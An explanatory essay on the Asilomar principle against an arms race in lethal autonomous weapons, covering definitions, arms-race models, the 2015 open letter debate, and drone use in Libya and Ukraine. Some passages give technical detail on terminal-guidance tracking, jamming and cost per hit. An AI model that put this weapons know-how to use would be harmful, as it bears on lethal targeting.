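# The Asilomar AI Arms Race Principle and the Avoidance of an Arms Race in Lethal Autonomous Weapons

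## What autonomous weapons are, and what makes a competition an arms race

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 guidelines for artificial intelligence that researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The eighteenth is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Whether this advice is useful depends on whether such a race is already under way, whether it would be as dangerous as the signatories believed, and whether governments could avoid it. The answers depend on what "lethal autonomous weapon" and "arms race" mean, and neither term has a universally accepted definition.

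Most people in the debate use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. The usual term in United Nations talks is "lethal autonomous weapon."

### One attack, from search to impact

Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds to destroy air-defence radars, is one of the oldest and clearest examples of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys it by crashing into it.

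A crew launches Harpy towards a region where they expect enemy radars. They don't need to know where the radars are, which IAI advertises as a selling point. The drone circles over the region while its receiver scans for radio emissions (the search). When it picks one up, onboard software checks whether the signal looks like an enemy radar's (identification). If it does, that emitter becomes the target (selection), and the drone dives onto it and explodes (engagement). No person approves the dive. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous", which is roughly accurate.

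The check in the middle of that sequence tests for what *Target profiles* (2020) calls a "target profile", the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The paper is by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works on the regulation of weapons. Harpy's profile is a kind of radio signal. For other weapons it might be a vehicle's shape, heat, speed or direction of travel. The crew chooses the profile, the area and the moment of launch, but does not choose, and usually cannot know, which object will match the profile, or exactly where and when.

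The degree of human control over this sequence varies. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects a target but cannot engage it until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can begin attacks itself while a person watches and can stop them. The guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship usually work this way, because a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late. With a human out of the loop, as with Harpy after launch, no one approves or supervises the attack.

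A weapon with a human "in the loop" is not autonomous, but one with a human "on the loop", who only supervises it, is. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) expressly counts supervised weapons as autonomous. This makes sense because a supervised weapon still fires if its supervisor falls asleep. The distinction is easy to get wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which describes the directive, equates the American definition of autonomy with "human out of the loop" and sets supervised weapons apart.

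The Pentagon calls a missile semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it homes in on a tank that a soldier has chosen. The same goes for a drone with terminal guidance, as long as a person chose the target. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone through the last stretch of its attack without a radio link.

The Pentagon counts a human's choice of a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, as selecting a target, but not the choice of a class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear under the directive whether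 a human still selected them.

A second difficulty, which matters more for arms control, is that the degree of human control can depend on policy while the hardware stays the same. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the human in the loop. An inspector looking at the drone on the ground could hardly tell which arrangement its owners use.

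Having a human in the loop does not guarantee much human control. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complain that the phrase once implied hands-on remote control but now often means a person who presses "go" with little idea of what the system is doing or why. This concern has led to calls for "meaningful human control", a contested standard under which people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. The United States instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase its officials describe as deliberately flexible. Neither standard includes a test for whether a weapon meets it.

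### Fixed rules, learned models and the quarrel over definitions

Just Security dates Harpy to the early 1990s, others date it to the late 1980s, and IAI claims more than forty years of field experience for it. Building it did not require modern artificial intelligence. Its software compares a signal with a fixed description, so engineers can say in advance what will and will not set it off.

A weapon that relies on machine learning identifies targets differently. Its developers train a model on many images instead of writing down what a tank looks like, and the model arrives at its own statistical pattern, which even they may be unable to read. Such models tend to do well on material that resembles their training data and can fail abruptly on other material. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues,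 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes a less obvious failure, in which developers train a model on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning can make the model worse in the tropics, where nobody is testing it.

They therefore propose to single out weapons and military software that meet two criteria:

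1. The system needs machine learning or similar AI methods in order to function, and those methods bring risks of their own, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or degrading in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. At least one capability that depends on AI contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it.

Harpy fails the first criterion, so it is excluded. The second criterion covers decision-support systems, which most definitions omit. These are software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, draws almost the opposite boundary in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It includes any weapon whose strike is triggered by sensor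 readings and a target profile, however crude the technology, but excludes decision-support software.

| | ICRC | U.S. Department of Defense | Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | Autonomous | Outside the directive | Not covered |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Missile homing on a target that a soldier picked | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Covered if it depends on machine learning |
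| AI software that proposes targets to an officer | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |

A naval mine fits the plain wording of the definition, odd as that seems, because someone activates it and a passing ship then sets it off with no further human action. Critics of the American wording say it also covers heat-seeking missiles. The Pentagon lists mines as an exception, which is practical but not very principled.

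Other definitions are too narrow. One influential proposal counts a weapon as autonomous only if it expands its own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that this excludes most systems now in service or close to it. A government could sign a ban on such weapons without giving anything up. This is one reason states were still sharply divided when they met in Geneva in March 2026, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) records.

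The choice of definition also determines which weapons the Asilomar principle covers. If mines count, navies have had autonomous weapons since the nineteenth century, and the principle came too late to prevent countries from acquiring them. If only self-improving machines count, the weapons it covers do not exist yet. The two criteria identify what has changed in recent years, but they also suggest that simple weapons are less dangerous. Landmines are about as simple as autonomous weapons can be, and their triggers are predictable, but no one can predict who will step on them, and they have killed and injured many civilians.

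### What the laws of war ask of an attacker

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, binds anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, although it does not mention these weapons by name. An attacker must distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. An attack is unlawful if the likely civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The attacker must also take precautions, such as verifying the target, and must not attack soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

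These duties fall on people. With a rifle or a guided bomb, a commander judges one target at a time. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon must judge, before activating it, every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That is feasible if the target is a warship, which is military by nature and remains so. It is much harder for a truck that soldiers have borrowed, because an identical truck may be carrying a fleeing family. It is hardest for people, because to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to aim it. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict.

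The US government is more optimistic. In a 2018 white paper, it argued that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less harm to bystanders. Both claims can be true, because a weapon that accurately hits whatever matches its target profile may still hit a surrendering soldier.

### When a competition becomes a race

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up weapons faster than they otherwise would because each responds to the other. Rising numbers of weapons alone do not prove that a race is under way. Two countries may both buy more drones only because drones have become cheaper, in which case neither is reacting to the other. American officials have openly described such a reaction, stating, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if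 its competitors do.

States can enter an arms race even if none of them is aggressive. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make its rival less secure and provoke a response, which makes the first state less secure. The standard way to show this is a small table in which two states, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or to arm. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

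| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. So A arms whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

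Real states face this choice every year, which changes the calculation. Suppose each state promises not to arm as long as the other doesn't, and to arm permanently if the other breaks the promise. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and then loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If it values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, it gains nothing overall by cheating as long as *d* is at least one half. Restraint can then last without a world government to enforce it. But restraint is not guaranteed, because if both states always arm, neither has a reason to stop alone.

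This analysis assumes that the other side notices the breach at once. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years, the cheating side collects the extra payoff for *k* years before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ ½. For five years of concealment, *d* must be at least about 0.87. Verification helps by keeping *k* small. The Altius is a worrying example because inspectors can count missiles in silos, but the difference between a supervised drone and an unsupervised one may lie in a software setting.

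The payoffs in the table are open to dispute. Governments may not want to be the only side with these weapons, and may arm only because they fear being the only side without them. If so, mutual restraint should be worth 4 and arming alone 3, which makes restraint the better choice for any state that thinks its rival more likely than not to hold back. Reassurance might then be enough to secure restraint, whereas the original payoffs require punishment for arming. Uncertainty about the weapons' value, however, encourages arming. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that policymakers who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate their importance to avoid investing too little.

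### Richardson's equations

The payoff table has only two settings, arm or restrain. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who had served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wanted to know how far a build-up would go, and wrote down a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term *ay* represents the first state building faster the more arms its rival has, and *a* measures how strongly it responds. The term *mx* is the amount by which cost and fatigue slow the first state's build-up, which grows with its own arsenal. The constant *g* represents grievances and ambitions that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. In the second equation, *b*, *n* and *h* have the same meanings for the other state.

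If two identical states with m = n = 1 and g = h = 1 did not react to each other (a = b = 0), each would settle at an arms level of 1. If they do react, with a = b, the levels stop changing when ax − x + 1 = 0, that is, at x = 1/(1 − a). For a = b = 0.5, that level is 2. For a = b = 0.9, it is 10, and nine-tenths of each state's arms exist only because of the other side. For a = b = 1.1, the formula gives a negative number, which is impossible for an arms level, and arms grow without limit. In general, the build-up levels off when *mn* is greater than *ab*, so that fatigue outweighs reaction.

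Starting from zero, the levels develop like this:

| Time | a = b = 0.5 | a = b = 0.9 | a = b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 3.93 | 6.49 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 6.32 | 17.18 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 8.65 | 63.89 |
| In the long run | 2 | 10 | no limit |

Early on, a competition that will soon end looks almost the same as one that will never stop, so a few years of rising budgets are weak evidence of which kind it is.

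One-sided restraint works better in the equations than in the payoff table. If the first state stays at a = 1.1 and only the second reacts less strongly, at b = 0.8, the product *ab* is 0.88. Because this is below 1, the runaway race levels off, at 17.5 for the first state and 15 for the second. Those are large arsenals, and the more restrained state ends up with the smaller one, but the growth stops without any agreement.

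Richardson's model is of limited use as a forecast. He described the equations as a picture of what people would do if they did not stop to think. The model assumes that states do not plan ahead, bargain or sign treaties, and that no war interrupts the build-up. It also assumes that they see each other's arsenals instantly and correctly, and that their reaction strengths never change. Arms are a single quantity, which suits battleships better than software, since an update could turn a thousand supervised drones into unsupervised ones without changing *x*. The model also includes only two states. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and so speed up competition among the great powers, but the equations have no term for this outside influence.

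## The 2015 open letter and the 2017 Asilomar principle

The Asilomar principle condenses into one sentence an argument that AI researchers had published eighteen months earlier, in an open letter of July 2015. The letter came out of a frustrating trip to Geneva that April by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He spoke there to diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Russell doubted that moral appeals would move governments that distrust one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest.

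In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Russell recalled worrying about how small and numerous autonomous weapons could be. Without a pilot or crew, a weapon can be tiny. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and their owner could release them all at once because nobody has to supervise each one. (A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone, which is roughly the volume of the tin, so a million is about the upper limit.) Russell concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspected that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy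 who might build such weapons.

Russell had the idea for the open letter, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, led the effort, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected the signatures. Walsh said in Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". He and Russell announced it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. A day later the institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), which campaigns for a ban. By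 2022, according to Russell, 4,667 AI researchers had signed.

### The argument of the letter

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), is only four paragraphs long. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention will be feasible within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
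3. They need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply.
4. Once they are cheap and common, they will reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. They are ideal for assassinating people, destabilising countries, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group.
6. Therefore governments should prevent the race by banning offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

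The conclusion also requires that a ban would work. The signatories defended this by analogy, writing that chemists and biologists had supported successful treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had supported those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space.

The first four steps are forecasts, and eleven years is long enough to test them. The signatories' forecast about feasibility was controversial at the time but has held up well. Human Rights Watch and a group of twenty Nobel peace laureates expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics thought they would take 18 months at most. In 2017 Russia's ambassador to the Geneva talks still put them 25 or 30 years away. By 2022 Russell was pointing to a Turkish multicopter the size of a dinner plate as proof that they existed. Harpy had been seeking out radars for decades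 by then, but the signatories had in mind small armed quadcopters that search for people.

The forecast that autonomous weapons will be cheap rests on the price of their parts. One of the letter's drafters wrote in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) that a credit-card-sized computer cost $30. The signatories went further and predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", but a low price alone does not explain how far that rifle spread. A critic observed in the University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* that the Soviet Union gave Kalashnikovs to insurgents it favoured, and that after its collapse the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. The spread of autonomous weapons will therefore depend on who supplies them as well as on what they cost, and the wars in Libya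 and Ukraine provide early evidence on both.

The forecast of a race is harder to check, because it concerns cause and effect. The drafter argued that rivals would respond to each other out of fear of relative gains, meaning that a government worries about a rival catching up even while it grows stronger itself. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, had recently said that letting American technical superiority erode too far would undermine deterrence. The drafter argued that if the United States learned to fight with swarms of cheap autonomous machines, its competitors would want to do the same, and "they already want it". That last remark weakens the argument, because if competitors want the weapons anyway, American restraint would do less to stop them than the letter implies.

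The claim about assassination and ethnic killing is more a description of what the weapons would be good at than a forecast. Russell later gave the example of a swarm that kills every male between 12 and 60 in a city. It would leave no radioactive crater, and an attacker could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

### Ackerman, Arkin and the case for better robots

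Within days, Evan Ackerman (2015), in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*, answered that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so engineers should find ways to make them ethical. Ackerman, who covers robotics for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gave a commercial reason. Companies and armies both want quadcopters that fly longer, carry more and need less supervision, and no one is going to stop research on delivery drones.

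A writer replied in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* that a futile ban is not necessarily harmful. But it could be harmful if only some states obeyed it. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons despite widespread horror at them. A later critic, in The Cipher Brief's *Killer Robots Drive Concern*, feared that a ban would keep law-abiding states from using automation to defend themselves.

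Ackerman conceded that autonomous weapons might make it easier to decide to use force. He thought this had been true of every weapon since the thrown rock, and that cruise missiles had already made the decision about as easy as it could get. He cared more about whether robots could fight with fewer casualties than people. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he turned soldiers' rules of engagement into conditions a robot could check with its sensors: whether the target is armed, whether the weapon is pointed at you, whether it has gone off, and whether it hit you. A self-driving car that is 5% safer than its owner is worth having even if it sometimes crashes. He suggested that, by the same reasoning, engineers might have a duty to develop armed robots that reduce casualties.

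The questions suit a guard deciding whether to shoot back. They are much less useful for a drone sent to find and kill soldiers, most of whom will not be pointing anything at it. A child with a toy gun, an example Human Rights Watch had used, might well count as an armed attacker on the first two questions.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the humanitarian argument more carefully by starting from how badly people behave in war. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he lists reasons soldiers commit war crimes, including revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and pleasure in killing. A robot feels no anger and, more importantly, doesn't need to protect itself. When it is unsure whether someone is an enemy, it can hold its fire even at the risk of being destroyed, which few soldiers can do reliably. Arkin also thought that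 robots working alongside soldiers might deter abuses by recording what they saw.

Arkin's counterpoint in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One factor was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. Arkin believed that machines could avoid this error, but a machine-learning model is prone to a similar one because it classifies new scenes using patterns from its training data.

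Arkin wanted to use such robots only in narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, fighting snipers or guarding a perimeter. He would confine them to wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and deploy them alongside soldiers who could override them. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until researchers had established whether the humanitarian benefits were real. Like the signatories, he would have kept autonomous weapons off the battlefield in 2015, but he wanted research to continue and the question of whether to use them later to stay open.

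### The reply by Russell, Tegmark and Walsh

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh jointly answered Ackerman in IEEE Spectrum in early August. In October they also answered Sam Wallace, a former US army officer who had called their proposal "unrealistic and dangerous" (Tegmark 2015, *Wallace defends AI weapons*). Walsh and Russell each explained their reasons at greater length elsewhere.

Walsh (2015), in *Why we should ban killer robots*, accepted that soldiers commit atrocities and that robots can follow precise rules. But he said that nobody knew how to build an ethical robot, that he expected this to take many decades, and that an enemy can hack any computer. His argument from drone strikes was weaker. He cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by American drones were not the intended target, and inferred that computers would do much worse than the people who had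 made those decisions. Arkin could have cited the same figure as evidence that people make such decisions badly.

Russell's answer is better because it holds even if the robots are accurate. Arkin and Ackerman compare a robot with a soldier in the same situation. We can infer the total harm from that comparison only if armies use robots in the same places, against the same targets and as often as they use soldiers. If robots kill half as many civilians per attack as soldiers do, but armies launch three times as many attacks because they no longer risk their own people, civilian deaths rise by half. Armies also don't need near-perfect machines. Russell observed that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that a commander who worries about failure can send three. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.2%, but there are then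 three machines that might hit someone else.

The Vice writer had a simpler objection, that ethical robots help only if the people who program and command them care about sparing civilians. Arkin's restrictions depend on the same goodwill. A state that buys a robot to clear rooms in a war against another army can also use it on its own citizens.

The signatories defended the word "offensive" less well. The philosopher Jai Galliott had once supported the campaign against these weapons, but in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015) he called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". One of his arguments was that navies already had such weapons, including the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. Walsh replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that the Phalanx is defensive and that the letter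 did not call for a ban on defensive weapons. His example of an offensive weapon was a Samsung sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which he said could identify and kill intruders up to four kilometres away.

But a robot that guards a border is about as defensive as a weapon can be. Arkin had listed guarding that same zone among the missions suitable for robots, and the Oxford critic saw no relevant distinction between offensive and defensive robots. By 2022 Russell was using a clearer test: whether a weapon targets people. He wrote that anti-missile guns are autonomous but not lethal because they target missiles. The sentry robot fails this test because it targets people, whichever side of the border it guards.

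Neither Walsh nor Russell had an equally good answer to Ackerman's point about commercial drones. Walsh conceded that a treaty could not uninvent the technology, but hoped that stigma would keep companies from selling the weapons, as it had with blinding lasers. Stigma works on arms companies that have a reputation to lose, but does less to stop an armed group that buys ordinary quadcopters and adds software. The letter's forecast that the weapons will spread is believable because the parts are cheap and common, but this also makes its proposed ban hard to enforce. Russell later discussed a fallback that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. He disliked it because it would accept that machines may decide whom to kill, though inspectors could at least check a drone's weight.

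### How a ban became a principle

The Future of Life Institute brought leaders from academia and industry to Asilomar in January 2017. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first went through existing reports on AI, made a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one. Finally, all the participants stated whether they supported each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

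Such a high bar favours wording that hardly anyone could object to, which probably explains why the eighteenth principle is much vaguer than the letter. The 2015 signatories had asked governments for a ban, while the Asilomar participants agreed that a race should be avoided but did not propose how or by whom.

The eighteenth principle is easy to confuse with the fifth, "Race Avoidance", under which teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Two companies that rush untested chatbots to market would violate the fifth, whereas two rival armies that build ever larger fleets of autonomous drones would violate the eighteenth even if they tested the drones thoroughly.

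In March 2017 the institute published *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), which collected researchers' comments on the arms race principle. Anca Dragan of Berkeley compared autonomous weapons to "very cheap and easily accessible nuclear weapons" and assumed that avoiding a race would take international treaties. Walsh thought the race had already begun. According to Conn, the Pentagon requested $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in the 2017 budget. Work had said the new technologies were meant to preserve a military edge over China and Russia, which suggests that the Pentagon was at least reacting to rivals.

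Walsh worried that armies would begin with "stupid AI", which can't tell combatants from civilians and which despots, terrorists and hackers would misuse. Russell feared nearly the opposite, that the weapons would work well and that anyone could afford a million of them. As AI improves, Walsh's argument about recognition weakens and Russell's argument strengthens. Russell came to think that both sides had spent too much time on accuracy.

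Stefano Ermon of Stanford said he did not want his own contributions, or techniques the whole field was developing, to harm people, start wars or make weapons deadlier. In 2018 many researchers with similar concerns pledged not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. Arkin had already warned his colleagues that such a refusal would not be enough. If their research was of any value, he wrote in Communications of the ACM, someone would eventually use it in a military system, and turning down a particular source of funding would not absolve them.

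Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that a race should be avoided but said that whether it can be avoided "may be a much harder question". He thought the principle was useful mainly as a reason for countries to discuss the risks, as they had with atomic and biological weapons.

Dan Weld of the University of Washington hoped that there would be no race, but the principle bothered him because it "doesn't seem to have any operational form". He was right, because the principle condemns an outcome that several states produce together, so no single state clearly breaks it. Each government can deny that it is racing, insist that it only wants more accurate weapons, and blame its rival. In a security dilemma, both governments may even believe what they say. The ban proposed in 2015 would have given each state something specific to refrain from, whatever its rivals did.

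## Libya and Ukraine: how jamming pushes drones toward autonomy

The Turkish multicopter that Russell pointed to in 2022 was the Kargu-2, which dives onto its target and explodes. It became famous in 2021, when several news outlets suggested that it might be the first machine to have hunted people down by itself. They relied on two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo on that country.

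In spring 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish weapons and advisers, drove rival commander Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without a data connection to an operator.

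None of this establishes that a Kargu-2 selected and attacked a person without human help. The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon struck whom, and "remotely" suggests that someone was at the controls. The drone may have had a data link even if it could attack without one. The experts described no particular autonomous strike and identified no victim. James Vincent explained much of this in an analysis for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Vincent also wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" in these attacks, but the casualties in the experts' text are Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

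The experts also had no good way to find out whether anyone was controlling the drones. War and the pandemic kept them mostly out of the country, so they relied on witnesses and social media. The French site Theatrum Belli pointed out that they could hardly have known that nobody was in control without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. According to the EurAsian Times, the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. STM had an obvious reason to say so, and it had also advertised machine-learning software that could engage a "vehicle, person etc." As with the Altius, an outside observer can't tell which mode the drone is in.

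The experts had stronger evidence about who supplied the weapons. They called the arms embargo "totally ineffective" and described Turkey's technology as decisive in Haftar's defeat. This fits the Oxford critic's view that patrons matter as much as low prices in the spread of weapons. The experts also recorded that the Koral jamming system had neutralised Haftar's own drones. A commander who sees jamming defeat drones has good reason to want some that can attack without a radio link.

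### How a drone attacks without its pilot

The standard attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Soldiers call it an FPV, for "first-person view". The pilot needs one radio signal to send commands to the drone and another to receive the video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the noise grows stronger relative to the commands as the drone approaches the jammer. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 250 metres away from it, the noise arrives 1,600 times as strong as the commands.

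Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in March 2025. She found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the signal as the drone descends. The link can also lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

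Terminal guidance removes the need for the link at the end of the flight, which is where the pilot is most likely to lose it. An attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area and looks for a target on the video.
2. The pilot places a marker over the target and flips a switch. A box appears around the object.
3. The onboard computer stores the pattern of pixels in the box. In each new frame, it looks for the best match close to where the object last was.
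4. If the match is left of where it should be in the picture, the drone steers left. It repeats this many times a second until it hits.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that divides this work between two algorithms, one to track the target and one to fly the drone. A neural network continually updates the target's outline as the drone approaches. In a demonstration for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a pilot locked onto a car that an employee was driving, then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, or about 18 seconds at 100 km/h.

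The method works as long as the pilot can lock on from beyond the jammer's reach, for example at 500 metres when the jammer covers 300. According to CSIS, recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. But if the defender jams a zone several kilometres deep, the pilot loses the video feed before there is anything to lock onto. One widely used system partly solves this with a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone and the pilot can resume the search. If the zone extends beyond the drone's range, the attacker must either give up or let the drone find a target alone. Stronger jamming therefore gives the attacker a reason to let the drone choose its target as well as steer itself.

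A simple terminal-guidance tracker follows a pattern without recognizing it as a tank. If the tank drives behind trees or into smoke, or passes a similar vehicle, the tracking box can slide onto something else. Fog, snow and darkness make this worse. The drones usually hit the tank, but they are less precise than a good pilot and may miss the places where its armour is thin. The most serious legal problem is that no one can call off the attack once the link is gone, even if a soldier drops his rifle or a civilian walks up to the truck in those 18 seconds.

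### What defenders do about it

A defender who can't cut the link has to fool the camera or destroy the drone. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. These decoys can fool a pilot, in which case the tracker follows the decoy the pilot chose, or software that recognises targets by itself. CSIS credits such software with seeing through decoys and camouflage, but also lists both among its main problems. Both statements can be true if the advantage keeps shifting between the decoys and the software, and Ukrainian engineers do keep retraining their models on recent footage. In October 2026 the analyst Maksym Savanevskyi discussed decoys in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop the development") and explained why jamming may be losing its effect.

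Interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, now use the same technology. Ukraine has built faster ones with AI terminal guidance to catch Russia's jet-powered drones, according to The Strategist, an Australian commentary site. The Fourth Law wants to go further and post sentry drones in front of trenches, where they would scan the sky and launch themselves at incoming attackers. These would be autonomous weapons, but the kind that worried Russell least, because they target machines.

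Jamming makes autonomy attractive, but attackers can also avoid jamming by replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unspools behind it. Jammers can't interfere with the cable, so a human pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but both sides in Ukraine use these drones in large numbers.

### Hit rates, prices and numbers

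CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. The module from The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. To estimate the cost of a hit, suppose that a simple drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, and take the middle of each range. The middle column uses the 30–50% that CSIS gives for highly skilled pilots.

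| | Ordinary pilot | Highly skilled pilot | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Drones per hit, on average | 6.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Cost per drone | $500 | $500 | $600 |
| Cost per hit | $3,333 | $1,250 | $800 |

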